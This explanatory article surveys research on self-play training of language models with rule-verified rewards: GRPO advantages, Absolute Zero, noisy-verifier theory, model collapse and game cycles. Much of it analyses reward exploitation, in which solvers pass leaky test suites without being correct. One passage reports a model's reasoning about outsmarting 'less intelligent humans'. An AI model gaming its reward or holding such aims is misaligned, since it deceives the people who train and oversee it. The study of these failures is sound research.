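# Whether verifiable rewards keep self-play training from drifting: the evidence on plateaus, collapse and reward exploitation

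## How self-play training works and what a rule-verified reward adds

Self-play trains an AI system on games against itself or on tasks it sets itself. It produced programs that play Go at a superhuman level, and more recently researchers have applied it to large language models, mainly in mathematics and programming, where it could supply exercises that no person has to write. But a model that sets its own exercises, and perhaps grades them too, can become better at getting high grades than at doing the exercises. One proposed remedy is to grade answers by a fixed rule, such as running a program, checking a proof or comparing with a known answer, either all the time or in alternation with self-play.

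### Policy, reward, update

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that gives each possible action in a situation a probability. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). The model draws each token at random according to those probabilities, so two attempts at the same maths problem can differ. Each finished attempt gets a number called a reward. An update then slightly changes the model's parameters to make high-reward attempts more probable and low-reward attempts less so.

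In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward came from a reward model, a second neural network trained on people's preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on an openly released family of language models, replaced that network with a verification function that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. It called the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the domains where this is possible: symbolic mathematics, code with unit tests, formal proofs, questions with a database answer, and games with a winner.

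The same textbook lists only one failure mode for RLVR, answers that pass the check without being correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also covers the opposite error. It calls a wrong answer that the verifier accepts a false positive, and a right answer that it rejects a false negative. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reserves "verifier" for evaluators with soundness guarantees and calls learned or prompted scorers "judges". A proof checker meets that standard, but a unit-test suite meets it only for the handful of inputs it tests.

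### One group of four answers

Most of the experiments in this field turn rewards into updates with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, PPO, needs an extra network of roughly the model's own size to estimate how well an attempt ought to go. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of answers to the same question and scores each answer against the others:

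advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. Training makes the tokens more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. A cap on how much one step counts and a penalty for straying from a reference copy of the model limit these changes.

Suppose the model answers a question four times and only the first answer is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right answer (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58.

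| Right answers out of four | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

(The exact figures depend on the convention for the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. Dividing by three instead of four inside the formula would turn +1.73 and −0.58 into +1.5 and −0.5.)

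In the top and bottom rows, every answer's reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for right-or-wrong rewards, the update from one group equals the standard deviation of its rewards times a contrast between the right and wrong answers. The size of the update therefore depends on how much the answers disagree. They call a group "silent" if its answers are all right or all wrong. If the model succeeds with probability p, a group of G answers is silent with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For eight answers, that is under 1% at even odds and about 66% for a question that the model solves one time in twenty. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups are silent on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates. A common response,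 from *DAPO* (2025), is to discard silent groups and keep sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones.

In self-play, this arithmetic produces no training signal when a group's answers are all wrong, just as when they are all right. The formula also doesn't account for why an answer was rewarded. If all four answers are wrong and the verifier accepts one by mistake, that answer gets +1.73, the largest push in the table. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the push this large. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the division as a bias that some variants remove, though removing it gives less weight to hard questions with only a few right answers.

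### Opponents and proposers

"Self-play" refers to two arrangements. In one, an opponent game, the policy plays against a copy or an earlier version of itself, and the rules determine the winner. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, learned this way. The games stay difficult because the opponent improves along with the policy, and training needs no answer key.

The other arrangement has a proposer that writes tasks and a solver that attempts them. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) traces it to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in the early 2000s, in which one agent invents questions for another. These tasks need an answer key, but nobody has written one. The rules of chess determine the result of any finished game, however odd the play, whereas a self-written problem can be ambiguous, impossible or trivial, and the proposer's own answer can be wrong. Most of the recent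 self-play work on language models uses proposers and solvers, and most of the difficulties arise there.

### Absolute Zero, step by step

Absolute Zero, published in May 2025, shows how a Python interpreter can supply the missing answer key. One pretrained language model plays both roles under different prompts. Zhao and colleagues gave it a single example to start from, a function that returns its input unchanged, and no problems written by people. Every task concerns a program, an input and the output that the program produces, with one of them hidden:

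- **Deduction:** given the program and the input, predict the output.
- **Abduction:** given the program and the output, find an input. Any input that yields the output counts, because several may.
- **Induction:** given some input-output pairs and a short message, write the program. Python tests it on pairs that the solver has not seen.

For deduction and abduction, the proposer sees six earlier tasks, is asked for something different, and writes a program with an input. For induction, it takes a stored program and writes new inputs and the message. Python then runs the program. The task passes if the run finishes without an error and returns something, the program avoids a list of forbidden modules (including those for random numbers, dates and times), and a second run gives the same output. This last test, the determinism check, is needed because a program with a varying output has no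 right answer to compare against. Zhao and colleagues attribute the limit of two runs to their computing budget. A program that gives an odd result once in a hundred runs would still pass about 98% of the time. Tasks that pass go into a store, and the recorded output becomes the answer key.

The solver then attempts the tasks, and Python compares values. A right answer earns 1, a wrong but well-formatted one −0.5, and a formatting error −1. To pay the proposer, the system runs the solver eight times on the new task and takes the share of successes, s:

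proposer's reward = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise

The zeros remove tasks that are hopeless or trivial for the current solver. Zhao and colleagues describe the aim as tasks of moderate difficulty, but the formula gives its highest reward, 0.875, to a task that the solver gets right once in eight tries, and only 0.5 to one that it gets right half the time. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes another proposer-solver system, R-Zero, in which the proposer does get the most reward when the solver's confidence is near 50%. Absolute Zero's update also differs from GRPO's. It compares each reward with others of the same role and task type across the batch, rather than with those for other answers to the same question, so a task on which every attempt fails can still update the model.

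In the main result, self-play training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a seven-billion-parameter coding model, from 40.2 to 50.4 across three programming and six mathematics benchmarks. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although every training task was about code, and its programming score rose from 56.6 to 61.6. The best earlier model of that size trained by comparable methods scored 48.6, after training on 57,000 curated problems. The 1.8-point lead over that model is modest, since two of the benchmarks are thirty-problem AIME papers, where one more correct answer raises the overall average by almost 0.3 points. The 10.2-point rise over the starting model is much less likely to be noise. The gain was larger for a 14-billion-parameter model (13.2 points) and smaller for a 3-billion-parameter one (5.7). Llama 3.1 8B, from a different model family, gained 3.2 points,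 less than the 4.5 it gained from ordinary RLVR on human-written maths problems.

The full system raised the average score of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 39.8 to 46.8. In an ablation, the researchers trained only the solver, while the proposer wrote tasks without learning from its reward, and the average reached 45.4. About four fifths of the improvement therefore remained without any proposer training, at least at this scale and over runs of about 500 steps.

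Zhao and colleagues report several problems that checking outputs in Python did not prevent. When they asked the model to build programs from earlier ones, to make tasks harder, it often just returned the earlier program's result, which added no difficulty. Some programs declared global variables that revealed the answer; the researchers tried removing these, saw performance drop, and left them in. Favouring recent tasks when choosing examples for the proposer led to what they call potential collapse. In each case the Python executor verified the output but did not check whether the task was worth solving.

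Zhao and colleagues' reservation about oversight comes from the Llama run, where the model stated in one chain of reasoning that it aimed to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They call this an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that the method reduces the need for people to write tasks but still requires oversight for safety, a problem they leave to future work. Python scores the final answer and a format check scores the layout, so reasoning like this doesn't lower the reward if the answer is correct.

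### Two rewards for the same answer

A grounded reward comes from something outside the model, such as a program's actual output, while an intrinsic reward comes from the model's own outputs. He and colleagues divide intrinsic rewards into those that reward confidence and those that reward agreement among several answers. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) compares a grounded reward with an agreement reward on the task of predicting what a Python program prints. The solver gives sixteen answers. Under the grounded reward, each answer gets 1 if it matches the program's actual output and 0 if not. Under the agreement reward, each answer gets the fraction of the sixteen that match it, including itself.

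Suppose a program prints round(2.5). Python rounds halves to the nearest even number, so the output is 2, though many people would expect 3. If four of the sixteen answers are 2 and twelve are 3, the grounded reward gives 1 to each correct answer and 0 to each wrong one. The intrinsic reward gives 0.25 to each correct answer and 0.75 to each wrong one. Under the GRPO formula, the two rewards produce exactly opposite updates. The correct answers get an advantage of +1.73 from the grounded reward and −1.73 from the intrinsic one, while the wrong answers get −0.58 and +0.58.

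Now suppose that twelve answers are right and four wrong. The two rewards then give identical advantages, so the model learns just as much without the executor. With two competing answers, rewarding agreement always pushes the model in the same direction as rewarding correctness if the majority is right, and in the opposite direction if it is wrong. This is why intrinsic rewards can look excellent early on, when a competent model's majority answer is usually right, and why He and colleagues find that their success depends on whether the model's initial confidence matches correctness. The executor's output doesn't depend on the model's confidence, since round(2.5) returns 2 whatever the model answers.

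### Where a verifier can act

A proposer-solver loop requires a judgement at three points, and each judgement can be rule-based regardless of how the others are made.

A rule-based check can determine which tasks enter the training pool. Pu and colleagues call this filter the data gate. In its strict setting, the gate admits a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice, much as in Absolute Zero. When the gate is switched off, it admits any response that the system can parse.

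It can score the solver's answers, which is the role that "verifiable reward" usually brings to mind.

The executor can also score the proposer, whose reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. The reference answer is the executor's output for a grounded proposer and the proposer's own claimed output for an intrinsic one. An intrinsic proposer can therefore be rewarded for claiming a wrong output. If it claims that round(2.5) prints 3, a solver that correctly answers 2 counts as failing, and the easy task is scored as hard. Pu and colleagues set the proposer's reward to 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate, and don't reduce it to zero for tasks the solver never solves, so under their formula a false reference answer can earn the maximum.

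Absolute Zero uses Python at all three points, so its results cannot show which of them matters. Pu and colleagues varied the three separately and found that the gate was decisive in their setting.

### Four failures and how to measure them

Average reward, agreement among answers and the share of silent groups can all be computed from the training log alone, but none is enough to show whether training is going well. Agreement can rise because the solver has mastered the tasks or because its answers share a mistake. The solver's average reward can stay flat while it improves, because the proposer keeps writing harder tasks. In an opponent game, a model playing an equal copy of itself wins about half the time at any skill level. Each term below therefore involves a comparison with something the training loop did not produce.

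**Drift** is a growing gap between what the training signal rewards and what is correct or useful. It can be measured by tracking, through training, the average reward over a batch of answers minus the share of those answers that an outside reference marks correct. Pu and colleagues use the executor as the reference and call the result the intrinsic-grounded gap. In the rounding example, the intrinsic reward averages 0.625 and accuracy is 0.25, so the gap is 0.375. If all sixteen answers settle on the wrong answer, 3, the gap is 1. Their rewards are then equal, so the group gives no training signal and training on that question can't correct the error.

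When the training reward already comes from the executor, the same subtraction gives zero by construction, no matter how many wrong answers the executor accepts. Measuring drift under RLVR therefore requires a second reference that is not used in training, such as a stricter test suite or a person reading the answers.

A **plateau** occurs when true performance stops improving before reaching the level that was attainable. The halt is easy to see on a fixed set of held-out problems with known answers, but showing that a better result was possible takes further evidence, such as another run from the same starting model that got further. In Absolute Zero, the 3-billion-parameter model levelled off on tasks like those in its training after about 200 steps, while the larger models kept improving. Comparing it with larger models doesn't show whether this was a plateau or as far as a model of that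 size could go.

**Collapse** is a fall in true performance during training, sometimes to near zero. When it happens, accuracy on the same held-out problems drops below its earlier peak by more than it usually varies between checkpoints. Average reward is not a reliable sign of collapse, because an intrinsic reward can rise while accuracy falls.

**Reward exploitation** means earning reward without doing the intended task. The natural measure is the share of accepted answers that fail a second, independent check, and it can be high even when the verifier seldom errs. Suppose a verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers and never rejects a right one. If the solver is right half the time, about 5% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the solver is right 2% of the time, about 71% are. Comparing a predicted output with a real one presumably lets through far fewer than 5% of wrong answers, but a sparse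 set of unit tests may not. A proposer rewarded as in Absolute Zero gets the most reward for tasks that its solver seldom gets right, and on those tasks a given false-positive rate makes the largest share of accepted answers wrong.

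## What the mathematics predicts with and without a verifier

When only four of sixteen answers to round(2.5) are right, one update under an agreement reward pushes the model slightly towards the wrong answer. Most of the theory is about whether the effects of repeated updates cancel out, level off or keep growing. The theorems describe simplified training loops, and real self-play violates at least one assumption of each.

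### Rewarding the most common answer

He and colleagues prove a theorem about majority voting, an intrinsic reward that gives 1 to every answer matching the model's most common answer and 0 to the rest. The proof starts from a standard result. Suppose training maximises reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. (The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.) The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to

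(probability under the reference) × e^(reward ÷ β)

A reward of 1 multiplies an answer's odds by e^(1/β), so a weaker penalty (smaller β) raises the odds more. In this set-up the reference is the model from the previous round, and the odds are multiplied again each round.

When β = 1, each round multiplies the rewarded answer's odds by e, about 2.72. In this example, the model initially gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. Majority voting rewards the wrong answer, so its odds rise from 1.5 to 4.08 to 11.1 over two rounds. A grounded reward instead raises the right answer's odds from 0.67 to 1.81 to 4.93.

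| Round | Wrong answer under majority reward | Right answer under grounded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 80% | 64% |
| 2 | 92% | 83% |
| 3 | 97% | 93% |

The theorem assumes that the most common answer stays the same throughout training and that every round makes progress. Real training takes one gradient step per round instead of jumping to the best policy, so the proof assumes that each step covers some fraction of the distance. The total probability of all other answers then shrinks geometrically towards zero. If every step covered the full distance, that probability would eventually be multiplied by e^(−1/β) each round, or 0.37 in the example. In the limit, the model always gives the answer that was most common at the start, and the chains of reasoning leading to that answer keep their original proportions. He and colleagues call this sharpening because training amplifies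 a preference the model already had.

(Their main text asks only that the majority's probability rise every round. That isn't quite enough, because a rising probability can level off at 70%. The proof in the appendix uses a stronger condition: the fraction covered never drops below a fixed minimum.)

To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained on four problems from the MATH-500 benchmark, one at a time, with 1,024 sampled answers per step. On each problem, the same answer led throughout, rising from between 7% and 15% of the probability at the first step to between 98.5% and 99.8% at the fiftieth. The "majority" answer therefore doesn't need to start with more than half of the probability. An answer that starts at 7% can end up with nearly all of it if every other answer is rarer.

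The theorem predicts a ceiling rather than a general collapse. Accuracy on the training questions should end at the share of questions on which the starting model's most common answer was right. This is an improvement for a model whose most common answer is usually right. In an extreme test, He and colleagues computed the rewards once, from the first batch of answers, and then made 1,024 updates. The majority reward reached its maximum, while accuracy on three sets of competition problems fell to zero. With sharpening alone, the model would still have answered correctly where the majority was right, so a fall to zero needs a further cause, such as updates on some questions damaging the answers to others. The theorem treats each question separately, so it can't represent such effects between questions and explains only part of the rise-then-fall curves in experiments with intrinsic rewards.

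The proof covers only majority voting. He and colleagues sketch a proof for rewards based on the probability or entropy of the model's text, and they say self-certainty, which rewards distance from a uniform distribution, needs separate analysis. Their abstract's claim about "all intrinsic methods" is broader than what they prove.

The assumption of a stable majority also holds less well in self-play. With 1,024 answers the vote is nearly deterministic, but training runs often sample only eight. In the 40/60 example, eight answers give the right one an outright majority about 17% of the time and a tie another 23%, so the early updates don't all favor the same answer. The proposer also keeps changing the questions, so few of them get fifty consecutive rounds of training.

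The choice of reference matters too. GRPO usually penalizes distance from a fixed copy of the model. With a fixed reference, the multiplication happens only once, and the wrong answer's probability in the example would stop at 80%. A fixed reference gives little protection when β is small. At β = 0.1, the probability would stop above 99.99%.

### Verifiers that make random mistakes

A grounded reward in the table above never errs. Now suppose that the verifier accepts right answers with probability TPR (the true-positive rate) and wrong answers with probability FPR (the false-positive rate). An accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one 0, so a right answer earns TPR on average and a wrong answer FPR. The expected gap between them is

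J = TPR − FPR

Statisticians call this Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, follow this gap through GRPO. If the model answers wrongly with probability w, the mean reward is TPR − Jw. Subtracting the mean leaves a right answer with Jw on average and a wrong one with −J(1 − w). These still differ by J, and dividing by the standard deviation σ makes the gap in advantages J ÷ σ. In the limit of many small updates, w then changes at the rate

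−η × (J ÷ σ) × w²(1 − w)²

where η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. Above zero, wrong answers die out. Below zero, they take over. At exactly zero, training has no systematic effect. Rad and colleagues call this switch a phase transition, and they summarise the positive side as "rate, not fate": noise slows learning without changing where it ends.

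Majority voting fits the same scheme, and the model's starting probabilities determine the sign of J for each question. If the most common answer is right, the vote accepts every right answer and no wrong ones, so J is 1. If the most common answer is wrong, the vote accepts it and rejects every right answer, so J is negative.

The earlier verifier, which accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, has a J of 0.95. Training with it moves in the right direction even when the solver is right only 2% of the time and most accepted answers are wrong, because a right answer always earns 1 while a wrong one earns 0.05 on average.

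Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, on 10,239 Python problems with unit tests. They randomly reversed the tests' verdicts at chosen rates and ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run. The model started at about 12.8% accuracy on held-out problems.

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
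| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The effects go in the directions the theory predicts. The experiment is less informative about "rate, not fate", because the noisy runs ended well short of the clean one and 1,410 steps are too few to show whether they would have caught up. Rad and colleagues say they remain agnostic on this.

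At J = 0.3, accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting right ones, and the division by σ may explain why. A model that is right 13% of the time earns reward on about 74% of its answers from the lenient verifier and about 4% from the strict one. The standard deviations of the reward are 0.44 and 0.19, so the equation predicts that learning starts about 2.3 times as fast under the strict verifier. This roughly matches the measured gains of 3.2 points with the strict verifier and 1.8 with the lenient one. Rad and colleagues instead cite their formulas for late training, but those imply that rejecting right answers does more harm, since the error eventually falls as 1/t² without false negatives and only as 1/t with them.

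The equation fits the collapse at J = −0.1 less well. It predicts that accuracy initially falls at about a fifteenth of the speed at which it rises under a perfect verifier. In the experiment, accuracy fell by 12.6 points while the clean run gained 8. Rad and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that a deteriorating model writes longer answers, which exceed the length limit and score zero even when the reasoning is sound. This would add false negatives and lower J further.

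The assumption that matters most for self-play is that the verifier's errors are random. A test suite that misses an edge case accepts the same bug every time. In the earlier example, the solver is right 2% of the time. If the 5% of its wrong answers that pass all use one gap in the tests, this exploit has a probability of 4.9% and earns full reward on every attempt, just as a right answer does. Both then become more common at the expense of all other answers. Under He and colleagues' formula they keep their ratio, so the model ends up using the exploit 71% of the time. In Rad and colleagues' equations for GRPO without a penalty, the most common of several equally rewarded answers, here the exploit, eventually takes all the probability. As the exploit makes up more of the wrong answers, the false-positive rate rises and J falls from 0.95 towards zero. The equation allows for changing rates,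 but a J measured before training no longer predicts the outcome.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested the theory on false positives that occur naturally in test suites. As a positive J predicts, these did not become more common on average. But their share mostly held steady instead of disappearing, even when training ran twice as long, and close to half of the mistaken reward went to answers with real bugs, concentrated on a predictable subset of tasks. J can therefore be positive on average while some tasks keep rewarding wrong answers.

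J is also negative when the proposer supplies a wrong answer key. A penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model reduces the damage but does not reverse it. Rad and colleagues show that with this penalty the model settles at an intermediate accuracy, which is still below the reference model's when J is negative.

With a perfect verifier, a question that the model never gets right produces only silent groups, so the equation gives no movement at w = 1. Movement is fastest when the model is right half the time. On a question that it solves one time in eight, the model improves at only 29% of that speed. Absolute Zero rewards its proposer most for tasks of this difficulty, though Absolute Zero's update differs from the one in the equation.

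### Retraining on filtered output

A model can also improve itself without reinforcement learning, by generating examples, discarding those that a verifier rejects and imitating the rest. Concern about such loops goes back to a 2024 paper by Shumailov and colleagues, which described "model collapse", where models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered output drift away from the original data and lose variety.

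Estimating a single number shows how drift happens. Each generation draws a finite sample from the previous generation's estimate and fits a new estimate to it. The sampling errors add up because nothing corrects them. If every round uses the same sample size, the expected squared error from resampling is twenty times as large after twenty rounds as after one. Larger samples in later rounds can keep the total error bounded, and mixing in real data helps, but neither lets the loop use its own output to improve on its starting data.

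Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, ask when a filter is good enough to prevent this. They study a two-class problem in which a generator mislabels a fraction p of the examples. The verifier keeps correctly labelled examples with probability φ and mislabelled ones with probability ψ. After filtering, correct labels outnumber wrong ones if (1 − p)φ is greater than pψ, which rearranges to

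p < 1 ÷ (1 + ψ/φ)

With unlimited data, a linear classifier trained on the examples that survive filtering gets every prediction right if the share of wrong labels before filtering is below a breakdown point, and every prediction wrong if it is above. Without a verifier, the breakdown point is 50%. A verifier that keeps every correct label and 5% of the wrong ones raises it to about 95%.

The verifier therefore can't correct a generator that is wrong 98% of the time in this setting, although GRPO with the same error rates would learn. The results are compatible because Feng and colleagues consider only one round, after which the classifier adopts whichever label is more common among the examples that pass the verifier. A model that instead reproduced the proportions of labels in those examples would go from 2% right to 29% after one round and 89% after two, if the verifier's mistakes stayed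 random.

Their experiments relax the theory's assumptions in stages. In one, they trained a transformer on 200,000 examples to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices. Its answers were within 1% of the true values on 20.2% of test cases. When it produced fifty candidates per matrix, at least one was that close in 60.4% of cases, but the candidate it rated most probable was that close in only 19.2%, so the model could produce good answers that it could not pick out. A new model trained on ten million unfiltered examples from the first did worse than the first, whereas filtering the examples with a perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy.

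The breakdown formula predicted the order of the results better than it predicted the exact threshold. New models began to beat the generator when the breakdown point reached about 0.65. Feng and colleagues call this close to the generator's error rate, but the generator's accuracy of 20.2% implies an error rate of about 0.80.

In their second experiment, a fine-tuned Llama-2 model wrote news summaries, and different verifiers chose which ones to train on. Llama-3 selected no better than chance even though it writes better summaries, so skill at a task evidently doesn't guarantee skill at judging another model's attempts at it. When Llama-2 selected from its own summaries, the resulting model was better than the original. Feng and colleagues attribute this gain to a larger pool of news articles, from which Llama-2 could pick easy cases.

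The results so far apply to a single round, and repeating the process can change the outcome. *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports that retraining on reward-filtered examples, with the same amount of data each round, first improved a model and then degraded it.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyse repeated filtering in linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Their verifier has an internal estimate of the true parameters, which they call its knowledge centre, and accepts a data point if it is close enough to what that estimate implies. Filtering pulls each new fit towards the centre. They prove that if the number of accepted examples grows without limit over the rounds, the model converges to the knowledge centre, which matches the true parameters only if the verifier is unbiased. A stricter verifier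 speeds up convergence but doesn't change the values the model converges to.

Suppose the true value is 10 and the verifier's centre is 11. A model that starts at 8 generates data around 8, and the verifier keeps mostly the higher values, so the next estimate is higher. The estimate climbs past 10 and settles at 11, so its error falls from 2 to roughly 0 and then rises to 1. A model that starts at 14 improves until its error is 1, while the error of one that starts at 10.2 rises from 0.2 to 1. In Yi and colleagues' model, this happens even though the verifier's set of possible parameter values includes the true one. Early gains are therefore weak evidence that a verifier is sound, because a biased one can produce them too.

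Experiments outside linear regression gave similar curves. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for forty rounds on the tenth of its output that a verifier rated most realistic. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, a standard measure of the generator's distance from real images fell to 21.17 (lower is better), compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000. Weaker verifiers led to an early plateau or to decline. They also trained a small language model to summarize news over fifteen rounds. With filtering, it improved and then levelled off. Without filtering, its score stayed near the starting level and didn't collapse during those rounds.

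These theorems are partly reassuring for self-play with an executor. A program's recorded output is an unbiased answer to "what does this program print?", so on that question the verifier's centre coincides with the truth. But the theorems take the questions as given. Feng and colleagues draw the inputs from the true distribution and use the generator only for labels, and Yi and colleagues keep equal numbers of accepted examples in every direction of the input space. A self-play proposer chooses its own inputs, so it can stop covering whole areas of a subject while every answer in the training pool remains correct.

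### When a proposer can keep finding new theorems

Most earlier theory of self-play concerns games between opponents, in which strategies can cycle instead of improving. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) analyses the proposer-solver arrangement. The solver is a prover that writes formal proofs, and a proof checker verifies them.

They picture all theorems as points in a network. Two theorems can be neighbours only if every prover of the kind in training has a similar success rate on both. Suppose that a prover "knows" a theorem when it can prove it at least half the time. The similarity condition then guarantees that it can prove every neighbour at least a quarter of the time. Each round of the loop runs as follows:

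1. Train the prover on theorems with known proofs until it knows all but a fraction ε of the current distribution.
2. Pick one of those theorems and move to a random neighbour.
3. Let the prover attempt the neighbour, and discard it if the success rate is too low.
4. Record a proof that the checker accepts, and add the theorem to the next round's training data.

Whether the known set keeps growing depends on how well connected the network is. Chen and Li require a constant κ such that, for any finite set of theorems, the links leading out of the set make up at least 1/κ of all the link-ends inside it. (This is the version for a proposer that picks all neighbours with equal probability.) If ε is below 1/(2κ²), the number of known theorems after t rounds is, with high probability, at least a constant times

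((1 − ε) ÷ (1 − 1/(2κ²)))^(2t)

which grows exponentially. For example, κ is 2 in an endless branching tree where every theorem has four neighbours. Training must then fail on less than 12.5% of the distribution. At ε = 5% the guaranteed growth is about 18% per round, and at 20% the guarantee disappears.

A chain of theorems, each linked only to the next and the previous one, has no such κ. Only two links lead out of the known stretch, however long it is, so it gains at most two theorems per round. Chen and Li's illustration of neighbouring theorems, a family of discrete-logarithm problems, forms a ring and has the same limitation. The proposer needs a subject that keeps branching, and nobody has shown that formal mathematics does when divided up in this way.

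The theorem shows how self-play might get past the barrier in Rad and colleagues' equation, where a question with no right answers stays unsolved. The prover never attempts a theorem it has no chance of proving. It first learns to prove a similar one, and the similarity condition means that some of that ability transfers. In effect, Chen and Li assume the transfer between questions that the one-question theorems leave out.

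The checker must be sound because training in this model requires a correct proof for every theorem in the pool. Otherwise, errors from one round would become training data for the next.

Other assumptions are harder to satisfy. Chen and Li assume that a fixed number of examples always brings the failure rate down to ε, no matter how many theorems the loop has reached, but a real model has finite capacity. Their proposer takes random steps and does not learn, so it has no reward to exploit. A proposer rewarded when the solver fails, as in Absolute Zero, can move towards tasks that are hard for uninteresting reasons.

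A large set of known theorems may also lack variety. It could consist of ever longer arithmetic problems, and Chen and Li point to signs of this in practice. STP, which trains a prover and a proposer together, needed filters to remove artificially complicated conjectures. In Minimo, which learns from scratch, the proposer drifted towards longer statements instead of deeper ones. Chen and Li suggest measuring variety by counting the theorems within a few steps of what the prover knows, and they design a proposer that spreads its choices accordingly. A proof checker can't ensure variety, because it accepts any correct proof, whether the theorem is deep or padded.

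## Evidence from games scored by fixed rules

In a board game, the only goal is to win, and the rules determine the winner without error. Games therefore show what self-play does when the scoring is perfect.

### Programs that learned by playing themselves

In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, trained the backgammon program TD-Gammon on games against itself. His previous program, Neurogammon, had learned from records of 400 games he played himself and reached an intermediate level. By 1993 TD-Gammon had played 1.5 million games and was nearly as good as the best human players. In 1998 it lost a hundred-game series to the world champion by only eight points, and experts adopted some of its unusual openings. TD-Gammon learned from wins and losses, but it also used board features Tesauro had designed by hand for Neurogammon.

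In 2017, AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go with a single design and beat a leading program in each. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes it as the first system to be both general and strong. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it searched about 80,000 positions a second in chess, compared with 70 million for its opponent, Stockfish. AlphaZero learned which positions to search entirely from self-play, and it must have selected them well enough to make up the difference.

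### Winning every round without getting better

Despite AlphaZero's success, self-play can fail to make a player stronger overall even when every game is scored correctly. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example. A player that always chooses rock trains against a copy of itself and learns to choose paper. The next update switches to scissors, which beats paper, and the one after that returns to rock, which beats scissors. Each new version wins every game against the one before, yet after three updates the player is back where it started. Against the full set of three strategies, every version has one win, one loss and one draw.

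Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, give a formal account. For any two players v and w, let φ(v, w) be the probability that v beats w, minus one half. They call a game transitive if each player has a rating f such that

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

and cyclic if every player's average of φ over all possible opponents is zero. They prove that any symmetric two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Few games are purely one or the other.

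Suppose each update adds 5 percentage points of general skill and switches the player to whichever of three styles beats its current one. A style that beats the opponent's adds 20 points.

| Match | From skill | From style | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2 against version 1 | +5 | +20 | 75% |
| Version 3 against version 2 | +5 | +20 | 75% |
| Version 3 against version 1 | +10 | −20 | 40% |
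| Version 4 against version 1 | +15 | 0 | 65% |

Version 3 loses to version 1 despite having more skill. If the updates added no skill, each version would still beat its predecessor 70% of the time, but version 4 would be no better than version 1. Each version can therefore keep beating the previous one whether or not the agent is making steady progress. Balduzzi and colleagues write that self-play relies on the assumption that beating the latest version means beating all the earlier ones too.

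Smaller updates don't help. In a game that Balduzzi and colleagues use as an illustration, each player is a point on a disc and

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

The quickest way for a player at v to beat its current self is to move in the direction (v₂, −v₁), at right angles to the line from the centre. Each small step beats the player's previous version, and together the steps take the player round the disc.

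In a mostly transitive game, self-play has an advantage over training against a fixed opponent. Elo ratings assume that the probability of winning is an S-shaped function of the difference between two players' ratings. The curve is nearly flat at both ends, so a player far ahead of its opponent wins almost every game and learns almost nothing, much as a GRPO group of all-correct answers gives no signal. An opponent that improves at the same pace keeps the player on the steep part of the curve.

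### Keeping the old opponents

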